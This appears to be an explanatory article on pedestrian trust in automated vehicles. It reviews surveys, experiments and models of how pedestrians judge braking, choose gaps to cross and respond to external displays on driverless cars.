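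The study's 603 participants, recruited in China, first answered questions about their understanding of ordinary trucks and automated driving technology, and about their trust in both and in automated trucks. They then watched a virtual-reality video, filmed from the side of a single-lane road, in which nine automated trucks approached at 20 km/h. The time between trucks grew from two seconds to nine, and participants pressed a button to show when they would cross. On average, they let about five gaps pass and accepted one of 5.35 seconds. Afterwards they rated how risky the crossing felt.

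Ye and colleagues analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions. Each coefficient gives the change in one variable, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in another. Trust in automated trucks was associated more strongly with trust in automated driving technology (0.38) than with trust in ordinary trucks (0.14). Participants seem to have thought of an automated truck more as automation than as a truck. Those who understood automated driving better also trusted automated trucks more.

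Trust had no significant direct effect on the gap people accepted. People who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing (−0.17), and people who saw more risk waited for longer gaps (0.49). Multiplying the two implies that someone one standard deviation more trusting than average would accept a gap about 0.08 standard deviations shorter. Motamedi and colleagues reached a compatible result in an online survey of 212 people about crossing in front of fully autonomous vehicles. Perceived safety and understanding stood out among the outside influences they tested, which also included trust.

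Participants rated the risk after they had chosen a gap, which weakens the claim that trust works only through perceived risk. Someone who had let six trucks pass may have called the crossing dangerous partly to make sense of her own caution. The trucks also kept a constant speed, and the researchers deliberately left out a zebra crossing, where Chinese law would have required the trucks to yield. Whether a gap was long enough therefore depended mostly on walking speed, and trust that a truck would brake mattered little. That trust could matter far more at a crossing where a pedestrian needs the vehicle to stop. Three-quarters of the participants were men, four in five were under 35, and 40% had professional experience in transport.

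Expectations carried over from a familiar technology can be wrong when its name overstates what it can do. According to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, the American motoring association AAA found that 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names such as Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive unsupervised. A pedestrian who believes this may expect too much of an ordinary car using such a system.

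### News of other people's incidents

Far more people read about a driverless car crash than see one. Longoni and colleagues investigated how widely people generalise from news of AI failures in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. The studies concerned AI in government, but people claiming benefits are like bystanders near a driverless car in that they usually cannot choose whether they deal with a human or a machine.

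In the basic design, participants read a news article about a serious mistake, such as an official calculation that cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half read that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, doing similar work elsewhere would make a mistake.

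| Study | Participants | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, disability benefits | 205 recruited online | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 1b, social security | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 1c, benefit fraud checks | 202 with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 2, unemployment benefits | 502 recruited online | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

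The effect size d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and a value of 0.35 is modest. A randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The technology workers generalised about as much as everyone else, so technical knowledge did not appear to reduce the effect.

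Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference and attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all alike. In the second study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 versus 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the effect. The third study tested the explanation directly by telling some of its 403 participants that states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. Participants who weren't told this gave average ratings of 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. Those who were told gave average ratings of 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be chance.

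The third study also counts against the idea that people simply hold machines to a standard of perfection. If they did, they should have rated algorithms more harshly whether or not the algorithms were alike. But participants had read a note saying that the algorithms would be hard to group together at all, and some may just have given the answer they thought was expected.

Everyone in the first three studies read bad news, so part of the difference may reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. This is less of a concern in the second and third studies, where everyone was told that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average. Participants gave all their ratings minutes after reading the article, so the studies cannot show how long the effect lasts.

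### Opinion polls after publicised crashes

In early 2017, AAA found that 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, the same as a year earlier (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The figure after that death was 73%, and Andrew Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, described trust as slipping. Both reports can be right only if fear had dropped below 73% in between. The crashes that spring, which included another death, apparently undid part of an improvement and left people no more afraid than in early 2017.

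A year after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, only 19% of the people AAA surveyed said they would be comfortable putting their children or other relatives in a fully self-driving car (Insurance Journal, 2019). Yet 55% believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, so many people expected the technology to become common but would not be comfortable with their families using it.

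The effect of the Cruise crash is harder to isolate. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that the share of Americans who would trust a self-driving car was 15% in AAA's 2022 survey, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that fear fell from 66% in 2024 to 61% in January 2025. The crash could have lowered trust, which then partly recovered. But other news between the 2022 and 2024 surveys could also explain the fall, and the four-point rise in trust is smaller than the 4.4-point margin of error that AAA gave for its 2025 survey.

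Incidents continued as fleets grew. Joshua Hawkins (2026) pointed out in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software fixes had not always solved the problem. In August 2026, a father in San Francisco saw a Waymo stop within 13 feet (4 metres) of his two-year-old daughter, who had fallen on a crossing. He said the car had nearly run her over, while the company said it would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*).

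Polls from 2026 show no collapse in trust, and no surge either:

- In February, 71% of 5,119 American adults told the Pew Research Center that they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).
- Most Los Angeles County residents doubted the safety of robotaxis in a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 people between February and May. Only 5% had used one in the period it asked about, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).
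- The market-research firm J.D. Power's index of confidence in automated vehicles stood at 39 out of 100, unchanged in two years. Over the same period the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% (Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*).
- Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, described a public that was warming to the cars by October.
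- Britons were the most wary of eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars, in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. Most Londoners felt uncomfortable too, though they tended to believe that such cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones (YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*).

The repeated surveys use questions that differ too much to form a single trend. Taken separately, they suggest that publicised crashes move opinion by a few points and that a majority is uneasy every year. Most of them are also about riding in an AV, and a person who would never get into one may still expect it to brake for her. When Batur and Pendyala asked about walking or cycling near an AV, only 22% of respondents said they would feel comfortable. About one in five said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving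 car than in front of a human driver. Jayaraman's participants were much more confident, though the two studies put different questions to different people.

### People who have ridden and people who have not

In AAA's account of its 2025 survey, AAA official Matthew Conde suggested that most people had never seen a fully autonomous vehicle and that some of their fears might quickly subside once they had. Poll results seem consistent with this. Of the 5% of Americans who told Pew they had ridden in a driverless car, 40% felt very or extremely comfortable with the idea of doing so. Among everyone else, the figure was 5%. Batur and Pendyala found that nearly 72% of riders would feel comfortable riding alone, against 21% of others. Riders were also about three times as likely to say they would cross in front of an autonomous vehicle. One in five respondents overall said they would, which implies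 roughly 18% of non-riders and just over half of riders.

Batur and Pendyala conclude that experience "strongly shapes attitudes", but their survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether the experience or the attitude came first. People who distrust driverless cars tend not to hail them. Pew's figures would look the same if riding changed nobody's mind and comfortable people were more likely to ride. About 7% of adults are very comfortable with driverless cars, and about two of those seven percentage points are people who have ridden in one. So about 30% of very comfortable people have ridden, compared with about 3% of everyone else. A gap that large is not surprising for a service that nobody has to use.

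Some of the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders would exist even if riding had no effect, because riders also differ from other people in age and education. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in an AV, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education. The share was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those aged 65 and over. Younger, richer and better-educated people were also more comfortable with AVs in general.

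Even if riding caused the whole 35-point gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, it could not yet have moved national opinion much. Doubling the share of riders from 5% to 10% would raise the share of people who tell Pew they are very comfortable by less than two percentage points (5 × 0.35). Flat national polls are therefore weak evidence that riding has no effect on people's comfort. A better test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone before and after.

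Riders also see far more than bystanders do of how the cars treat pedestrians, which may be why riders say they would cross in front of one. Neither survey compared people who had met AVs in the street with people who had not.

### Judging every maker by one maker's failure

Whether it is a mistake to think worse of all AVs after one company's crash depends on how much the companies' cars have in common. Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies buy their algorithms from various contractors or build their own, so people are probably wrong to assume that these systems are alike. Their participants stopped over-generalising when they learned this, so their reasoning was sensible but had started from a false assumption.

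Cars from one company that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. A resident who hears that one Waymo drove past a stopped school bus therefore has good reason to be wary of every Waymo near school buses, though she would be wrong to distrust every human driver because one did the same. A software update weakens the inference about Waymos, but by less than it might seem if the fix does not work, as in some of the cases Hawkins lists.

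A crash by one company's car is some evidence about another company's cars. Suppose a pedestrian is equally unsure about makers A and B and thinks that each has about 2 chances in 10,000 of failing to stop for her. A crash by A raises her estimate for A to 6. If she believes that the two makers' failure rates have a correlation of 0.25, the simplest consistent revision is to raise her estimate for B by a quarter as much, from 2 to 3. She should leave B's estimate alone if the correlation is zero and raise it as much as A's if the correlation is one. The true figure is probably well above zero, because rival companies use similar kinds of sensor and face the same awkward streets, but well below one, because they write their own software and decide for themselves when a car is ready for the road. The size of the revision should also depend on the cause of the crash, since a sensor blinded by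 low sun is better evidence about a competitor than a careless test programme is.

None of these studies asked people how far they would generalise from one AV maker to another, so the argument that they generalise too far rests on an analogy with benefit offices. If people do generalise widely, good news about one maker should affect their trust in others, as bad news would. Pedestrians might then trust a newcomer's cars because of Waymo's record, which would put them at more risk than unfair suspicion would. Vafa's participants learned less from successes than from failures, so trust may spread more slowly than distrust.

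Some errors begin earlier, with what people count as a machine's failure. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo. The headline of ABC7 San Francisco's report, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), names only the Waymo. The following month, a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police, and he died. CBS News' headline, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), gives the order of events, but Waymo is again the only company named. Someone who skimmed both headlines could count two failures by driverless cars, although according to these accounts another car hit the pedestrian first each time.

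## Predicting a car from how it moves

A pedestrian who knows that a car drives itself still has to watch how it moves to predict what it will do in the next five seconds. Giles and colleagues, in *At the Zebra Crossing* (2019), split her decision to cross into two questions: whether she can get across before the car arrives, and whether the car is yielding to her. If the car keeps a steady speed, she can answer the first with one good look. The second takes longer because she has to notice that the car is slowing down.

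### Apparent size and time to arrival

An approaching car fills more and more of a pedestrian's view. If it is heading almost straight at her, its apparent width is the angle

θ = 2 arctan(w / 2Z)

where w is the car's width and Z its distance from her. That angle grows at the rate

θ̇ = wv / (Z² + w²/4)

where v is the car's speed and the dot means "rate of change". Because the distance is squared, the image of a distant car hardly changes while that of a near one swells rapidly. Psychologists call this looming.

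Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives, very nearly, the distance divided by the speed:

τ = θ / θ̇ ≈ Z / v

A car's time to arrival is how long it would take to reach a person at its current speed. The psychologist David Lee pointed out in 1976 that the person can in principle judge this from the car's image alone, without knowing its width, distance or speed.

People do not rely on time to arrival alone, though. Suppose two cars are both 3.2 seconds away, one travelling at 30 km/h and the other at 60. The slower car is 27 metres away and its image grows by 1.3 degrees per second. The faster car is 53 metres away and its image grows half as fast. Experiments have repeatedly found that more people cross in front of the faster car, which would do more harm if it hit them and needs about four times the distance to stop.

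### Choosing a gap

Gap acceptance is the decision to cross in the time available before a vehicle arrives. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, modelled it for a stream of cars. They gave each gap a score

V = c₀ ln θ̇ + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + c₃

and turned the score into a probability of crossing, p = 1 / (1 + e^−V). The growth rate θ̇ is that of the oncoming car at the moment the previous car has passed. The c's are numbers estimated from the data, and c₀ is negative because people refuse gaps in front of cars that loom quickly. X₁ equals 1 if the car looms at least as fast as the most threatening one the pedestrian has already let pass, and 0 otherwise. X₂ equals 1 if the car behind it looms no faster, so that waiting would cost her little.

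The two comparisons improved the model significantly on data from a walk-in pedestrian simulator at the University of Leeds. They also offer an alternative to the idea that people become more reckless the longer they wait. Earlier findings on this idea conflict, and a review of them found too little evidence for a steady relationship between waiting time and risk-taking. Someone who has refused several gaps may be cautious, or may have seen a better gap coming.

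The model assigns each car a fixed level of threat, which suits traffic that does not yield. A car that is slowing down has to be modeled differently, because the threat it poses changes while the pedestrian is deciding.

### Why braking is hard to see

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and starts to brake at 2.24 m/s² when it is 43 metres away. It will stop after six seconds, 2.9 metres short of her. At constant speed it would reach her in 3.2 seconds, slightly longer than the 3.0 seconds she needs to cross a 4.2-metre lane at 1.4 m/s.

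| Seconds after braking starts | Distance | Apparent width | Apparent width had it not braked | Time to arrival at its current speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0 m | 2.5° | 2.5° | 3.2 s |
| 1 | 30.7 m | 3.5° | 3.7° | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 20.7 m | 5.3° | 6.7° | 2.3 s |
| 3 | 12.9 m | 8.4° | 37.5° | 1.9 s |
| 4 | 7.3 m | 14.8° | Already past | 1.6 s |
| 5 | 4.0 m | 26.7° | Already past | 1.8 s |

After one second of braking, the car looks only 0.2 degrees narrower than it would have if it had not braked. The pedestrian cannot make that comparison, because she sees only the braking car, whose image keeps growing. By the time the difference is obvious, a car that had not braked would almost have reached her, so it is sensible for her to wait until she is certain before crossing.

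The time to arrival is also misleading. Within about half a second of the start of braking, it falls below the 3.0 seconds she needs to cross, and it stays there until the car has almost stopped. If she relied on it alone, she would stay on the kerb for five seconds, although she could have crossed safely at any moment.

The better clue is how quickly the time to arrival is shrinking. At constant speed it shrinks by one second per second, so its rate of change, τ̇, is −1. If the car brakes at a rate a, then

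τ̇ = aZ/v² − 1

A car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is shorter than Z whenever τ̇ is above −0.5. A pedestrian who could perceive τ̇ accurately would therefore know at once whether the car was braking hard enough. In the example, τ̇ starts at −0.46, just above that threshold. If the car braked at 1.8 m/s² instead of 2.24, τ̇ would start at −0.57 and the car would reach her at 18 km/h. After two seconds its apparent width would be 5.5 degrees, compared with 5.3 for the car that stops in time.

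People seem to pick up something like this cue. In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) showed 30 people short clips of a driverless car approaching a 4.2-metre lane in the same Leeds simulator and asked whether the car was stopping or would drive past. When the car braked steadily from the start, participants were more likely to answer "stopping" the higher τ̇ had risen by the end of the clip.

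In a separate task, the same people walked across the virtual road. When the car did not brake, hardly anyone crossed if it started three seconds away, but over half did if it started six seconds away. Everyone crossed in front of the cars that yielded. When those cars started six seconds away, people crossed in two groups, one soon after the car appeared and the other when it had stopped or nearly stopped.

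Early crossing depended little on whether the car was yielding. With the car six seconds away at 25 km/h, people crossed early in 31 of 60 trials when it was braking steadily and in 32 of 60 when it was not braking. Early crossers apparently judged that they had time whatever the car did. Those who did not cross early had to work out what the car was doing, and many waited until that was almost clear.

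### Building up evidence

Evidence-accumulation models describe this kind of decision as a running total. A person takes in noisy information, adds it up, and acts when the total passes a threshold. Psychologists developed the models for laboratory tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, where the strength of the evidence stays the same throughout a trial. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, adapted them to a car, which supplies different evidence from one moment to the next. Their basic equation is

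dA/dt = −αA + s + ε

A is the accumulated evidence in favour of crossing, and the pedestrian starts to cross when it exceeds a threshold. The evidence arriving at each moment is s, which is negative when the car looks too dangerous. Random noise, ε, is why the same person may cross on one occasion and wait on the next. The damping rate, α, controls how quickly old evidence fades.

The momentary evidence depends on an adjusted time to arrival, G:

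s = arctan(m(G − G₀))

G₀ is the adjusted time at which the evidence favours neither crossing nor waiting, and m sets how strongly people respond to a difference from it. The arctan function stops the evidence from growing without limit once the car has stopped. The adjusted time itself is

G = τ + b₁(Z/v₀ − τ) + b₂(τ̇ + 1) + b₃H

The first adjustment is for distance and uses a v₀ of 50 km/h, the speed people expect of traffic. The second is for braking and is zero when the speed is constant. H is 1 if the car gives an explicit signal and 0 otherwise, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ weight the three adjustments. Once the car has passed, the model sets G to infinity.

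In the first of two experiments, 20 people wearing headsets stood at a virtual zebra crossing and pressed a button to cross. The best-fitting value of b₁ was 0.75, which means the formula gives a weight of one quarter to the actual time to arrival and three quarters to the time a car at that distance would take at 50 km/h. This weighting may be why people are too relaxed about fast cars and overcautious about slow ones.

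The braking term also improved the fit. People crossed more readily in front of a braking car than the extra time alone would explain, so they were responding to the braking itself. The model reproduced the two waves of crossing, and its predicted mean crossing time for each approach was off by an average of 0.37 seconds.

Applying the fitted values to the braking car in the table explains the two waves. The momentary evidence starts at about 0.8, falls to zero after three seconds and −0.2 after four, then climbs steeply to a maximum of about 1.6 as the car comes to rest. Even if it stayed at 0.8, the accumulated total would level off at about half the threshold, so people step out early only if noise pushes their total up. Once the car has stopped, the total rises to about the threshold, and a little noise is enough to push everyone else over it.

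The second experiment put 40 people in the walk-in simulator and asked them to cross between two cars. Pekkanen and colleagues kept almost all the values from the first experiment, and the average error was about the same. Flashing the headlights had the same effect on crossing as an extra 0.94 seconds of time to arrival.

Several of the model's parameters can compensate for one another, so their individual values are less certain than the predictions they produce together. The model also uses one set of values for all pedestrians, so it shows little about any one of them.

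Both problems are common. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that applied such models to drivers and pedestrians. Fourteen fitted a single set of values to everybody's data, and 23 were co-written by someone who also co-wrote the review.

Seven of the 28 studies compared accumulation with a simpler rule, in which people act as soon as a cue crosses a fixed threshold. Five favoured accumulation, all in studies of drivers. The only one about pedestrians, published in 2025, favoured a threshold model. It was a tough test of accumulation, because the study reused the model of Pekkanen and colleagues without refitting it. The fitted damping may also explain the result. It implies that half of any evidence fades in under 0.4 seconds, so the modelled pedestrian reacts mostly to what she has just seen, much as she would under a threshold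 rule.

Later models from Gustav Markkula's group at Leeds add the pedestrian's beliefs about the driver. In a 2023 model that Bontje and colleagues review, the pedestrian combines uncertain vision with a prior belief about what the driver will probably do. Only the versions with both this combination and evidence accumulation produced two waves of crossing. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) models the pedestrian as making the best choice her imperfect vision allows, with an aversion to looming.

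These models would naturally represent what people expect of AVs as a prior belief. Someone convinced that driverless cars always stop would need less evidence of braking before stepping out. None of the six pedestrian studies in the review used such an expectation as an input, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### Crossing without a driver's signal

If pedestrians predict a car mostly from how it moves, they should lose little when it has no driver to gesture to them. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) report on 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, observed in late 2017 at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Nobody sounded a horn, and two drivers flashed their lights. Of the 475 drivers whose hands observers could see, 19 (4%) gestured, as did about 6% of pedestrians.

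In interviews afterwards, around half of the pedestrians in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. But the sites mostly had 50 km/h limits, and people may signal more when they share slower streets. The observers also stopped recording eye contact because they could not tell when it had happened.

From a distance, pedestrians may not be able to see whether a car has a driver or where the driver is looking. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, asked 357 people online about photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 metres. Before seeing the photographs, 66% said they tried to make eye contact when crossing. At 25 metres, participants answered 90% of the time that they could not see whether there was a driver. At 15 metres, they answered 91% of the time that they could not see where the driver was looking.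 Afterwards, about three in ten participants changed their minds and said that pedestrians could not see through windscreens well enough for eye contact.

AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians decide whether to cross from the car's movement and later attribute the decision to the driver's gaze. This explanation fits the first wave of crossers. The braking car in the table would come within 25 metres about 1.5 seconds after it began to slow, and within 15 metres after 2.7 seconds. The explanation fits the second wave less well, because those pedestrians wait until the car is a few metres away. In 40% of answers at five metres, participants said they could see where the driver was looking, so a glance could still reassure them.

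In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore and colleagues drove a car with a hidden driver in everyday traffic and stopped it at a crossing without any signal. Every pedestrian crossed in front of it. Some were surprised by the car, and others did not notice that it looked driverless. Their companion video paper, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), reports little hesitation.

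This is good evidence that stopping is enough in a routine encounter. It is weaker evidence about AVs, because any pedestrian who didn't notice the empty driver's seat thought she was crossing in front of an ordinary car. Everyone in the study crossed, but that doesn't show whether some would have felt better or crossed sooner with a signal.

Other studies suggest that some pedestrians rely on seeing the driver when deciding whether to cross. AlAdawy and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, who fitted a dummy steering wheel to a right-hand-drive car so that the person who appeared to be driving was not. Many participants said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle because nothing confirmed that it had seen them, while most were willing to cross when the driver made eye contact. Similarly, Hensch and colleagues found in Chemnitz that people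 felt slightly safer when the driver was visible.

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Malmsten Lundgren's participants said what they would do, whereas Moore's pedestrians faced a car that had stopped for them. People also seem to want different information at different moments. AlAdawy and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that pedestrians look for the driver's eyes mainly when a car does something unexpected. If so, the driver's absence would matter mainly in the few encounters where the car's movement is ambiguous.

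de Winter and Dodou, who surveyed the arguments over external displays in 2022, list the dominance of movement cues as the first objection to them: there may be no gap left by the driver for a display to fill. Observations of ordinary traffic support that for typical encounters but say little about the ambiguous ones.

### Movements that mislead

Before it slows, a car that brakes late looks like one that will not stop. If the car in the table had waited another 1.5 seconds before braking, it would have needed to brake at 4.5 m/s², twice the original rate, to stop in the same place. Tian and colleagues included such late braking in their experiment. People recognised it less well than gentle early braking, even when τ̇ was similar, although harder braking should be easier to spot. Many more people waited for the car to stop completely.

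Other reviewed studies found that pedestrians understood sooner that a car was yielding when it braked early and lightly and its nose dipped noticeably, or when it moved closer to their side of the road. An AV can therefore make its intention clearer by braking earlier than it needs to, which takes a few extra seconds. When a car brakes late, pedestrians mostly wait too long, which is less dangerous than crossing too soon.

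People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a slow car is yielding. In the clips, some cars kept a constant 25 km/h and never yielded. Nearly 90% of participants initially judged that such a car was stopping for them when it was six seconds away, and 65% did at three seconds. They had to choose between "stopping" and "passing" after a brief look, and they corrected themselves as the car came closer. They also did not act on the impression while the car was far away, as fewer people crossed early in front of slow cars than fast ones. But later in the approach, when people were judging whether the car would yield, more of them crossed before a slower car had stopped. That is when people are most likely to cross by mistake in front of a slow car that will not stop.

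A creeping car gives a pedestrian conflicting cues. Suppose an AV three metres away edges forward at 0.5 m/s to see round a parked van. It would take six seconds to reach her, which is enough time to cross, but its image grows by 5.5 degrees per second, as fast as that of a car doing 30 mph only 16 metres away. A pedestrian who judges by time to arrival will cross, while one who reacts to this looming will freeze, which may be why the creeping Stanford car of 2016 made some people hesitate. The pedestrian also cannot tell whether the car is edging forward to see her or to go ahead of her.

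In most of these experiments the car follows a script, so it cannot respond when a pedestrian hesitates. In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, Yang, Lee and colleagues linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that a driver and a pedestrian could adapt to each other.

A car that stops well short of the crossing encourages people to go. In the headset experiment by Pekkanen and colleagues, people crossed earlier when the car was going to stop eight metres away rather than four. Stopping farther away required harder braking from the start, so people may have been responding to the braking and not to where the car would stop. A pedestrian may also take the extra distance as a courtesy to her. She is often right about a human driver, but a robotaxi waiting there for its remote staff could move off at any moment.

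Cars also stop for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. At their five sites without a zebra crossing, Lee and colleagues counted 126 vehicles that stopped for other traffic and 65 that stopped for the pedestrian under observation. At the zebra crossing in Munich, 39 stopped for the pedestrian and none for traffic. The observers had to infer each driver's reason and could count one vehicle under more than one heading, but the contrast is large. Stopping was a reliable sign of yielding at the zebra crossing but a poor one at the other sites.

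People can sometimes tell whether a car is slowing down for them. In *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (2024), 30 participants in headsets met cars that slowed down either for them or for another reason. The participants had only the cars' movement to go on, and they crossed more often when the car was yielding to them.

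## Displays that say what the car will do

A car slowing for a red light can move exactly like a car slowing for a pedestrian, and an external display could show the pedestrian which it is. Researchers call these displays external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) catalogues 70 designs that companies, inventors and universities had proposed by mid-2019. Abstract lights appeared in 48 of them, symbols in 20, text in 16, and human features such as eyes or a smile in 10; some designs combined several of these. Sixty-two had a display on the vehicle itself, and 12 projected images onto the road.

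### What a display can show

The simplest message is that the car is driving itself, which helps a bystander decide which expectations to apply. The message matters most when someone is sitting in the front seat. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) gives the example of a driver on the phone, who would alarm a pedestrian less if the pedestrian could see that the car was in control.

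A display can also show that the car has detected someone. In a virtual-reality experiment by Epke and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou describe, people who gestured that they wanted to cross stopped gesturing sooner if the car responded with the text "I SEE YOU" than if they got no response. But a car can detect a pedestrian and still drive on because it has priority, so the message could mislead anyone who takes it to mean the car will stop.

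Most designs show whether the car will stop. Dey and colleagues counted 45 that signalled yielding, but only 20 that signalled that the car was about to move off. A pedestrian in front of a stationary car needs the second signal more, because she can't tell from the car's movement what it will do next.

A display can also show how confident the software is. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Uncertainty on Display*, using a percentage on the front of a virtual car.

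### Statements and instructions

The message "I am giving way" describes only the AV's own planned braking, so the car needs no information about anyone else to display it. "Walk" is an instruction to the pedestrian, and it is safe only if no cyclist is overtaking the car and nothing is coming in the next lane. de Winter and Dodou report that many specialists, along with the current international guidance, advise against instructions for this reason. Large and colleagues note that the Highway Code similarly forbids British drivers to wave, flash their lights or sound the horn to invite pedestrians across. Dey and colleagues found advice or instructions in 29% of the designs they examined and warned that such messages raise questions of liability.

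The case for instructions is that people understand them. Pedestrian traffic lights already tell people when to walk, and de Winter and Dodou cite evaluations in which "Walk" and "Don't walk" were relatively unambiguous and quick to process. But a short message can still be ambiguous, since some people take "Go" as an instruction to them and others as the car's own plan. Text also demands more attention than a light, and the pedestrian has to know the language.

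Dey and colleagues point out that pedestrians may treat a statement as an instruction anyway, taking a message about yielding to mean that the car is asking them to cross. But the distinction still matters for people the message is not meant for. Only nine of the 70 designs could show a particular person that it was safe for her to go. *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle External Communication Using a Multi-Pedestrian VR Simulator* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which pedestrians thought a signal was meant for them when the car was yielding to somebody else. If the signal is "giving way", a pedestrian who makes this mistake has drawn the wrong conclusion from a true message, whereas "walk" would be false for her.

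Tran and colleagues then had 25 people cross a virtual road in pairs. They compared lights and a projected zebra crossing on the car with lit kerbstones and with smart glasses that showed each person their own message. All three were clearer than no display, but the signals on the car sometimes left people unsure whom it was stopping for.

### The Nottingham experiment

Most experiments on displays take place in virtual reality, where there is little else to look at. Large and colleagues instead tested their displays on people going about their day at the University of Nottingham. A driver disguised as a seat drove a Nissan Leaf around a route with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. A second researcher sat in the back in plain view, like a robotaxi passenger, and changed the displays by hand. The car kept to the campus limit of 20 mph, braked gently and gave way to everyone.

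The team compared three displays against having no display. The most human-like showed a face on a panel of lights at the front of the bonnet. Its eyes scanned from side to side, and when someone was waiting to cross, it smiled and a speech bubble read "I am giving way". The second design used the same panel to show a picture of a car and the words "giving way". It also had a strip of lights above the windscreen, where a moving spot blinked on the pedestrian's side. The third used only the strip.

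Researchers at the roadside invited people to answer an online survey, and 64 did. When asked whether the car was driving itself, 33 (52%) said yes, 20 were not sure and 11 said no. Large and colleagues report a figure of more than 80%, which combines the people who said yes with those who were not sure.

The team also coded 130 minutes of video, divided equally among the four conditions, which showed 520 pedestrians.

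| Display | Pedestrians | Average look at the car | Average crossing time | Gestured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and "I am giving way" | 276 | 2.9 s | 8.5 s | 9% |
| Car picture and "giving way" | 71 | 2.3 s | 8.0 s | 18% |
| Strip of lights only | 74 | 1.9 s | Not reported | 22% |
| None | 99 | 1.9 s | 7.6 s | 9% |

Only four of the 520 pedestrians crossed behind the car instead of in front of it, and in every condition more than 80% kept a steady pace. People looked at the car longer when it displayed the face than in any other condition, and they crossed more slowly than when it had no display. Large and colleagues attribute the slower crossings to curiosity, and some people did stop to take photographs. Crowding may also have contributed, since people tend to walk more slowly in a crowd. The face was shown for as long as the other designs, but almost four times as many people crossed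 in the footage of the face as in the footage of the car picture.

Just over 12% of pedestrians gestured at a car with no visible driver, and 47 of the 63 who did so were apparently saying thank you. The share who gestured was about twice what Lee and colleagues saw in ordinary European traffic. Some of them may have assumed there was a driver, or have been thanking the researcher in the back. The face display prompted no more gestures than having no display, so people may have been gesturing out of habit from ordinary traffic.

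In the survey, the displays had little influence on the decision to cross. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting at the kerb, 37 trusted the car to stop. Seventeen had noticed the display before deciding, and 10 said it had influenced them. All 10 had seen one of the two designs with a panel on the bonnet. Asked for the most important piece of information, 40% named the car's speed, 29% its distance and 16% the display. More than half of those who noticed a display in time made some use of it, so its small overall influence came largely from people not noticing it.

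The researcher switched the display to "giving way" when the car began to brake, so the message gave no advance notice. It could still have helped someone who was looking, since braking is hard to see at first.

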